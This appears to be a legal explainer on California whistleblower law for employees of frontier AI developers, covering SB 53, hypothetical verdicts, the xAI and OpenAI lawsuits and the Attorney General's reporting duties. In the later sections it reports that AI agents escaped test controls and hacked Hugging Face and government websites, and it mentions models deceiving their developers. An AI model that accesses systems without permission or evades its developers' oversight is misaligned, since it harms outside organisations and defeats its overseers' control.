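The company then asks for summary judgment, which in California requires at least 81 days' notice before the hearing. It argues that it planned the closure before anyone knew of a report. Ruiz answers that the closure explains why her project ended but not why she wasn't given another job at the company. The company can win at this stage only if every reasonable jury would find it highly probable that the director would have refused the transfer anyway. Because a vacancy was open and a message shows the director suspected her, the judge should send the case to trial.

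At trial, the jury answers a list of questions called a special verdict. The standard California form for section 1102.5 claims does not cover the extra elements of section 1107.1, so the lawyers would have to draft something like this:

1. Is the company a frontier developer?
2. Was Ruiz responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents?
3. Did she disclose information to the Attorney General?
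4. Did she have reasonable cause to believe that the information showed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk?
5. Did she have reasonable cause to believe that it showed a violation of the transparency chapter?
6. Was her disclosure a contributing factor in the company's decision to dismiss her?
7. Has the company proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her at that time anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons?
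8. What are her losses in pay, shares and emotional harm?

Questions 4 and 5 need separate answers because a "yes" to either supports the section 1107.1 claim, but only a "yes" to question 5 supports the section 1102.5 claim. If the form combined them, an appeals court could not tell whether she was entitled to the civil penalty. Nine jurors must agree on each answer, although they need not be the same nine each time.

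### Three verdicts

The trial takes place in April 2028. By then Ruiz has spent nine months out of work and lost $300,000 in salary. Shares worth $240,000 would have vested by the trial, but her new employer has given her shares worth $90,000, so her net loss on shares is $150,000. The jury values her emotional harm at $200,000. Her lawyer has worked 1,200 hours at $600 an hour, a total of $720,000. Her recoverable costs are $40,000, and the company's are $45,000. The jury does not find malice, so she receives no punitive damages.

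In the first version of the verdict, the jury answers "no" to question 6. The jurors believe the director's testimony that the guess about Ruiz was idle talk and that the other team's head had already decided whom to take. Ruiz has not met her burden of proof, so the jury does not reach the company's defense.

In the second version, the jurors think the director's suspicion played some part in the refusal. But the head of the other team testifies that the second vacancy needed a skill Ruiz lacked, and a job description written in January confirms it. The jury finds it highly probable that she would have lost her job even if she had not made the report.

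The third version has the same facts except that the company wrote the job description in April, after the dismissal. Some jurors still think the company would probably have let her go. Because "probably" is not enough, they answer "no" to question 7.

| | No contributing factor | Contributing factor, defense proved | Contributing factor, defense not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost salary | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
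| Net loss on shares | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Emotional harm | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Civil penalty | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Attorney's fees | $0 | $0 | $720,000 |
| Her costs | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| The company's costs, which she owes | −$45,000 | −$45,000 | $0 |
| Total | −$45,000 | −$45,000 | $1,420,000 |

Under *Ververka* and *Lampkin*, the first two verdicts have the same financial result, even though the jury in the second found that her report counted against her. The date on one job description makes a difference of $1,465,000.

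These figures also show why most such cases settle. If her lawyer puts her chance of winning at 35 percent, as in the earlier example, her average result is about $468,000, including the fees. A lawyer who expects to be paid only after a win may well advise her to accept $500,000. If she rejects a formal settlement offer and does no better at trial, she may also have to pay costs the company incurred after the offer.

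The result would be less certain if her letter had described only a danger and no violation of law. She could not recover the civil penalty, and the rest would depend on whether section 1107.1 allows damages. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees can pursue damages "for any harm suffered", in which case she could recover $1,410,000 in damages, fees and costs. If a court disagreed, her action would count as successful only if she won an order such as reinstatement, and she could then recover $760,000 in fees and costs. She could still recover the $650,000 in damages through the wrongful discharge claim, but that claim has a stricter test of causation and doesn't provide attorney's fees.

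### Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX

One lawsuit raises several of these questions, though under the older law. Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in California state court on 9 June 2026. Kim filed the suit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation and a few days after the nonprofit Center for AI Safety named Kim as its president, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

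Kim joined xAI in 2024 and later led the team building research tools for post-training, the stage when developers refine a model's behavior. He alleges he repeatedly warned that releasing the chatbot Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to Kim, Musk gave instructions for proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored them.

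Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports more of Kim's allegations. He says Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and preferred releasing an unsafe model to releasing a weak one. He also alleges that Ba misrepresented figures about a coding model to avoid an audit required by EU rules, until Musk intervened. Ba dismissed Kim in mid-September 2025, when Kim was about to present his safety findings to colleagues. Ba left xAI in February 2026.

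The suit accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim wants compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke California's whistleblower laws. They did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Neither a ruling nor the companies' formal answer seems to have been reported since.

Kim cannot rely on section 1107.1, because Ba dismissed him about two weeks before the governor signed SB 53 and more than three months before it took effect. California courts presume that a new statute applies only to conduct after it takes effect unless the Legislature clearly provides otherwise, and nothing in SB 53 does so. The date of the lawsuit makes no difference, because courts apply the law in force at the time of the dismissal.

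Kim's retaliation claim therefore presumably rests on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected violation of law. The companies may argue that he predicted future violations and did not report an existing one. The allegation about the European audit is the most specific, but section 1102.5 covers federal, state and local law, not foreign law. Kim would have a stronger claim if he showed that he warned of particular outputs or practices that already broke an American law, and his complaints about discrimination may be the best source of examples. Under section 1107.1, a warning about weapons of mass destruction might have been enough by itself if his role had made him a covered employee.

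The older law has one advantage for Kim, whom Ba allegedly dismissed just before a presentation. It also forbids punishing an employee because the employer believes the person "may disclose" information, while section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only "for disclosing" it. A developer that fired a covered employee the day before a first report could argue that section 1107.1 did not apply because the employee had not yet disclosed anything.

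A dismissal in 2026 can also fall outside SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover harm to children from a chatbot, so even if she could prove retaliation, she would probably need to show that she had reported a violation of law.

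### Federal contracts and federal law

SB 53, including its whistleblower chapter, does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Suppose Ruiz had tested a model built for the Defense Department under a contract that bars sharing the results with people without security clearance. If she sent the results to the Attorney General's office, the company could argue that SB 53 did not protect the disclosure.

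She could answer that a contract restricting disclosure does not require the company to fire anyone, so the company could have obeyed both the contract and SB 53. That answer is weaker if the contract obliges the company to remove staff who mishandle classified material. Reporting to a federal authority with the right clearance, such as the department's inspector general, is safer, and section 1107.1 protects it equally. The exception does not affect section 1102.5, which is not part of SB 53.

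Congress could also preempt SB 53, meaning that federal law would displace it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models, with the preemption lasting three years. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office expected a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Trahan had revised that bill by early December, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that neither the revised bill nor the two rival proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

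If a later bill preempted the transparency chapter, section 1102.5 would probably survive as a general employment law. Because it covers reports of federal violations, it could still protect an employee who reported a breach of the federal rules that replaced the chapter. Section 1107.1 would be less certain to survive. Its ban on retaliation regulates how a company treats its staff rather than how it builds models, but it applies only to frontier developers, and Congress might treat it as part of the same scheme as the transparency rules.

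No federal statute yet protects AI whistleblowers specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

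The bill would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and The Legal 500 gives the time limit for a claim as six years. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill would also cover reports to Congress, and an employee who won could get the job back with double back pay. Doubling Ruiz's lost salary alone would add $300,000.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Democrats take control of both houses that day, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley's bill has Democratic co-sponsors, including Senators Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, who could reintroduce it.

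## The Attorney General's part: receiving reports and the first annual summary, due from January 2027

Ruiz wrote to warn the Attorney General about a model, but her lawsuit concerns only what the company did to her afterwards. A 2003 hotline law and a few clauses of SB 53 govern what the office may do with her warning. SB 53 also requires a yearly summary of covered employees' reports, starting in 2027.

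### The hotline

The 2003 bill that created the burden-of-proof rule also required the Attorney General to run a whistleblower hotline. This requirement is in section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, in force since 1 January 2004 according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023). Anyone, employee or not, may call with information about a possible violation of state or federal law, or to report that a company has breached its fiduciary duty (its duty of loyalty and care) to its shareholders, investors or employees (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1102.7*). The California Department of Industrial Relations prints the number, 1-800-952-5225, on its whistleblower notice for workplaces.

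Under those terms, a warning about a dangerous model that breaks no law does not belong on the hotline. SB 53 changed this for covered employees, but not for engineers outside that group. Section 1107.1(c), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, lets covered employees use the hotline for any report that the section protects. They can instead write to the Attorney General. A letter is equally protected as a disclosure, though it may not receive the same confidentiality.

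The office must refer each call to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation". For unpaid overtime, that is clearly the Labor Commissioner. For a developer that ignored its own safety framework, it is the Attorney General, since nobody else can sue for the SB 53 penalty. The right authority is much less clear for a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI points out that no federal body has established jurisdiction over such risks, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change its conduct, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act without a violation. The office could therefore refer a serious warning to officials who have little power to act on it.

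Under subdivision (d), a hotline call cannot by itself start a legal time limit that runs from when somebody learns of a wrong. The subdivision does not extend the caller's own time limits. A hotline call is not a complaint to the Labor Commissioner, so an employee who loses a job still has to file one separately, normally within a year.

### How far the office must keep a name secret

While a hotline call is under initial review, the statute requires the Attorney General, or the agency handling the call, to keep the information confidential, including the identities of the caller and the employer. This contradicts LawAI's criticism that SB 53's outside channels have no anonymity or confidentiality requirements.

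The rule is narrow, however, because it applies only during the "initial review." Section 1102.7 does not define that term or set out what happens when the review ends. If an investigation lasts two years, the rule may not apply for most of that time. An employee could argue that information given in confidence stays confidential until someone has a reason to release it, but that reading would leave the words "during the initial review" with little purpose.

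The rule also protects only information disclosed "through the whistleblower hotline", and the rest of the section refers to calls, whereas Ruiz sent a letter. A judge might treat a letter to the same officials as equivalent. SB 53's call for liberal construction would support that reading, but it applies to SB 53, and the confidentiality rule is in the older act. LawAI's criticism is therefore fair for letters and emails. An employee who wants the rule's protection would be safer phoning first and noting the date and time of the call.

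Section 1041 of California's Evidence Code lets a public agency refuse to identify a person who told it in confidence about a violation of law, if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure in the case. The Attorney General's office could use this privilege if the state sued a developer and the developer demanded the name of the state's source. The privilege covers reports of violations, so it is a poor fit for a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

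An employee can call anonymously, but the office may then be unable to tell whether the caller is a covered employee, which affects whether the report appears in the annual summary.

Even complete secrecy at the Attorney General's office would not have protected Ruiz, because few people knew that the company had skipped the test and the research director guessed who had written. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly bar companies from trying to identify people who use the internal channel. The law has no such ban for outside reports either. Investigators can make guessing harder by requesting records on several models over a full year, or by sending the same questions to several developers. Both methods take longer, which is a drawback if the model is already in use.

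### Where a report can travel

Under section 22757.13(e) of the Business and Professions Code, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may each send covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Neither is required to send them, whereas hotline calls must be referred. The clause does not require the sender to remove names.

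Before sending a report, the sender must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list doesn't include risks to the employee, although the clause on the annual summary expressly protects employees' confidentiality. A careful official would black out the employee's name anyway, but an employee who wants this should ask for it in the report.

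A federal agency that receives a report may be able to act on a danger that California cannot, but it may also be a customer of the developer. Other states' attorneys general are not on the list of recipients, unless "appropriate state agencies" extends beyond California. This matters in practice because 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, as Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

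Section 22757.13(f) exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request a state agency's documents, so a journalist or a rival company cannot use the act to get Ruiz's letter. Unlike the hotline rule, the exemption has no time limit and applies to letters as well as calls. It does not cover reports by other employees, though an older exemption for complaints to the Attorney General's office probably does. Copies held by the Legislature or a federal agency come under separate open-records laws, which SB 53's exemption does not affect.

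An exemption from public records requests is also weaker than a duty of confidence, because it lets officials withhold a document but doesn't forbid them to discuss it.

### The annual summary

Section 22757.14(d) requires the Attorney General to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about reports from covered employees. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits it from releasing.

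The Attorney General's duty to produce an annual summary applies "beginning January 1, 2027". The same section sets an explicit deadline for the Department of Technology, which must review SB 53's definitions "on or before January 1, 2027". Because the wording differs, a first summary in the spring of 2027 would probably comply. As of early December 2026, the Attorney General's office had not published a summary or announced a date or format for one.

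Each summary covers reports that the Attorney General has "reviewed" since the last one. The first should reach back to 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, but no clause requires the Attorney General to review an employee's report by any date, or at all. This gives the Attorney General a good deal of control over what each summary covers. A report that arrives in November but that nobody reads until February may not appear until the next summary. A hotline call that the Attorney General's office passes straight to another agency might never count, because a different body reviewed it.

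The Attorney General sends the summary to the Legislature and the Governor, but SB 53 doesn't require the office to publish it. The July 2025 version would have required the office to "publish" a combined summary of safety incidents and whistleblower reports, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. The signed act uses "produce" and "transmit" instead.

The public will probably be able to read the Attorney General's annual summary. The exemption from the Public Records Act covers the employees' reports, not the summary of them, and by law the summary should contain nothing sensitive. Under the general rules on reports to the Legislature, the Legislature's lawyers also keep a public list of what agencies have submitted. A reader may have to ask for a copy, and the Attorney General's office would gain little by refusing.

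### What the summary will leave out

Only reports from covered employees count, so the summary leaves out warnings from contractors and from other staff, even those that section 1102.5 protects.

The summary also misses warnings that never reach the Attorney General. A covered employee may reasonably go first to a manager, the company's anonymous channel or a federal agency. A low total could therefore mean that developers fix problems internally, that their staff are afraid to report, or that few people know the law exists. Numbers from the internal channels would help distinguish these explanations, but developers share them only with their own officers and directors.

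Public protest doesn't count as a report either. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The summary could still show no reports for that year.

SB 53 also does not require any figures on retaliation. Employees who face retaliation will usually go to court or to the Labor Commissioner, neither of which has to tell the Attorney General. Legislators will need other sources to judge whether the ban on retaliation works.

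The Office of Emergency Services must produce a separate yearly summary of critical safety incidents, also beginning on 1 January 2027.

| | Attorney General's summary | Office of Emergency Services' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Covered employees' reports | Critical safety incidents |
| Who supplies the information | Covered employees | Developers, who must report, and members of the public, who may |
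| Dangers that have not yet caused harm | Included | Included only if a model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
| Express protection for employees' confidentiality | Yes | No |
| Recipients | Legislature and Governor | Legislature and Governor |

The incident summary may omit the best-known AI incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the agents had misbehaved during a test. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

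An employee's report about the same attack could still appear in the Attorney General's summary if the employee had reasonable cause to believe, for example, that the company had misled the public about catastrophic risk or that its testing posed a danger large enough to qualify. The main reason to have this second summary is that a company first decides whether its own incident meets the threshold.

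### How a small count can identify someone

Few companies fall under SB 53, and no official list of them exists. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is rough, because Brookings also states that no model had reached the computing threshold, whereas LawAI had identified two companies above it by January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) still treated which companies to cover as an open question in November. But the number is almost certainly small, which makes anonymity difficult.

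Suppose eight developers each have 12 covered employees, three of whom work on biological weapons risk. During the year, five employees report to the Attorney General, and the only report about biological weapons comes from company C.

| What the summary shows | People who could be behind it | Chance that a given one of them is |
|---|---|---|
| Five reports in total | 96 | 5 in 96, about 5 percent |
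| One report from company C | 12 | About 8 percent |
| One report about biological weapons, no company named | 24 | About 4 percent |
| One report about biological weapons from company C | 3 | About 33 percent |
| The same, dated to a quarter when one of the three was on leave | 2 | 50 percent |

The third row could expose a whistleblower to company C's managers, even though each detail looks harmless by itself and a stranger could learn no more about who made the report than from a bare total. If the managers know that a biological test went badly in the spring, they will recognize their own company and look at the same three people. If one of the three complained about the test at a meeting, the managers could easily guess who made the report.

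Blank entries also reveal information. If a table shows reports from all but one of eight developers, managers at the other seven know that someone on their staff made a report.

Statisticians usually handle this by withholding small counts. The federal agency that runs Medicare, for example, bars researchers from publishing counts of 1 to 10 patients. Under that rule, the Attorney General could not release even the total of five and would have to write "fewer than 11". The office could also combine several years, or describe the kinds of concern in general terms without giving numbers.

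Under SB 53, the Attorney General "shall not" include information in the annual summary that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, so the office has to drop any breakdown that would point to one person. The summary may therefore be of limited use to legislators, who could not tell whether five reports came from five companies or described the same failure at one. They can learn more if the Attorney General sends them the reports themselves under section 22757.13(e), but that clause gives employees' names weaker protection.

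### The Attorney General and OpenAI in 2026

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In the same release, the office asked anyone with information about "any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks" to contact it through its website. It repeated the request when it sued OpenAI, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

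Insiders are most likely to have such information, but the subpoena release does not mention SB 53, the hotline or the ban on retaliation. The invitation also covers some reports that the law does not protect. For example, neither whistleblower statute would protect an engineer outside the covered group who reported a badly built test environment without suspecting a breach of law.

The suit that followed on 16 November is the first by a state over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. It names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, plus 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out its two legal grounds:

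- The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission.
- A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

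The state wants court orders, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI admits it lost control of its agents, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled.

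The suit does not rely on SB 53, but some of its allegations resemble breaches of that act's ban on misleading statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while missing signs that agents had escaped. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that the statements concerned catastrophic risk as the act defines it, or a commitment in the framework. The Unfair Competition Law requires neither and also covers conduct from before 2026. That is probably why Bonta sued under it, though he has not given a reason, and he may be able to add an SB 53 claim later.

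The case doesn't visibly rely on reports from insiders either. Bonta drew on published reports, including OpenAI's own disclosures, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and the figure of 80 came from the company's answers to his office. The complaint's examples include a June incident in which OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. Employees may still have come forward, because investigators can use a confidential tip to decide what to ask and then prove the point with the company's own documents. That would be the right way to treat someone who still works there.

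NPR reports one allegation that directly concerns whistleblowers, namely that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If it did so through a contract or policy that stopped covered employees from going to the authorities, it broke section 1107.1. If managers only made clear that complaints were unwelcome, the section would not apply until they punished someone. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the suit as a whole by pointing to detailed technical and independent reports that the company had published and to stronger safeguards.

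Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. It could also reveal messages about employees who raised concerns, which those employees could use in their own cases. A settlement before trial might keep much of that material private.

### New York's portal for AI whistleblowers

New York has gone further in inviting reports. In September 2026 its Attorney General, Letitia James, issued an alert asking workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure online portal. In a briefing on Mondaq, a law firm advised companies to expect more investigations and more complaints from current and former employees and contractors.

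James addressed AI workers directly in her alert, promised confidentiality and asked about unsafe as well as illegal conduct. Bonta's requests went to the general public and concerned cybersecurity. California has the stronger written rule for hotline calls, because a statute requires confidentiality, whereas the Mondaq briefing cites no law behind New York's promise. But an engineer deciding whether to come forward is more likely to find and trust a portal made for the purpose than section 1102.7(c) of the Labor Code.

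James can already back the portal with New York's data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and her general authority to bring civil cases. The RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53, will require large developers to disclose safety measures and report incidents from 1 January 2027, and it gives James express power to sue.

Many AI companies have staff in both states, and a San Francisco engineer might prefer New York's portal. That would be risky for a covered employee reporting a danger that breaks no law. Section 1107.1 protects reports to "the Attorney General", which in a California statute almost certainly means California's, and to federal authorities, which do not include New York's attorney general. Reporting a violation of law to New York is safer, because section 1102.5 protects disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency" without limiting the phrase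 to California agencies. The simplest precaution is to send the same report to both offices on the same day.

### Help for an employee who has been punished

SB 53 doesn't authorize the Attorney General to sue on Ruiz's behalf, so the office can offer her little direct help. If she tells the hotline about her dismissal, the office must refer the call, most likely to the Labor Commissioner. It can also continue to investigate what she reported.

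Bonta's case against OpenAI suggests that the Attorney General could also use the Unfair Competition Law against gag contracts. That law covers any unlawful business practice, and a developer that imposes such contracts on its safety team violates section 1107.1. The Attorney General could ask a court to ban the contracts for everyone, which one employee's lawsuit might not achieve. SB 53 supports this reading because it leaves remedies under existing law intact. Ruiz would benefit little, because under the Unfair Competition Law a court can order a company to return money it owes, such as wages already earned, but not to pay for a lost job or unvested shares.

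Under Assembly Bill 594, passed in 2023, the Attorney General and other public prosecutors may also enforce specified parts of the Labor Code in court until 2029, and money they recover goes first to the affected workers. Whether those parts include section 1107.1 is untested. The Attorney General's office has limited staff and would probably bring such a case only against a company that had punished several people or whose retaliation had obstructed a state investigation.

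The office can also take a more limited part in an employee's case by filing a friend-of-the-court brief. It would have good reason to do so if an appeals court took up an open question such as whether section 1107.1 allows damages, since fewer employees will write to the Attorney General if they expect to recover nothing.

Ruiz has to prove that she disclosed information to the Attorney General before the company acted against her. A dated acknowledgement from the office would settle that point and take almost no effort to send. SB 53 does not require the state to provide one, so she should ask for one when she reports. She should have it sent to a personal address, because the company can read her work email.
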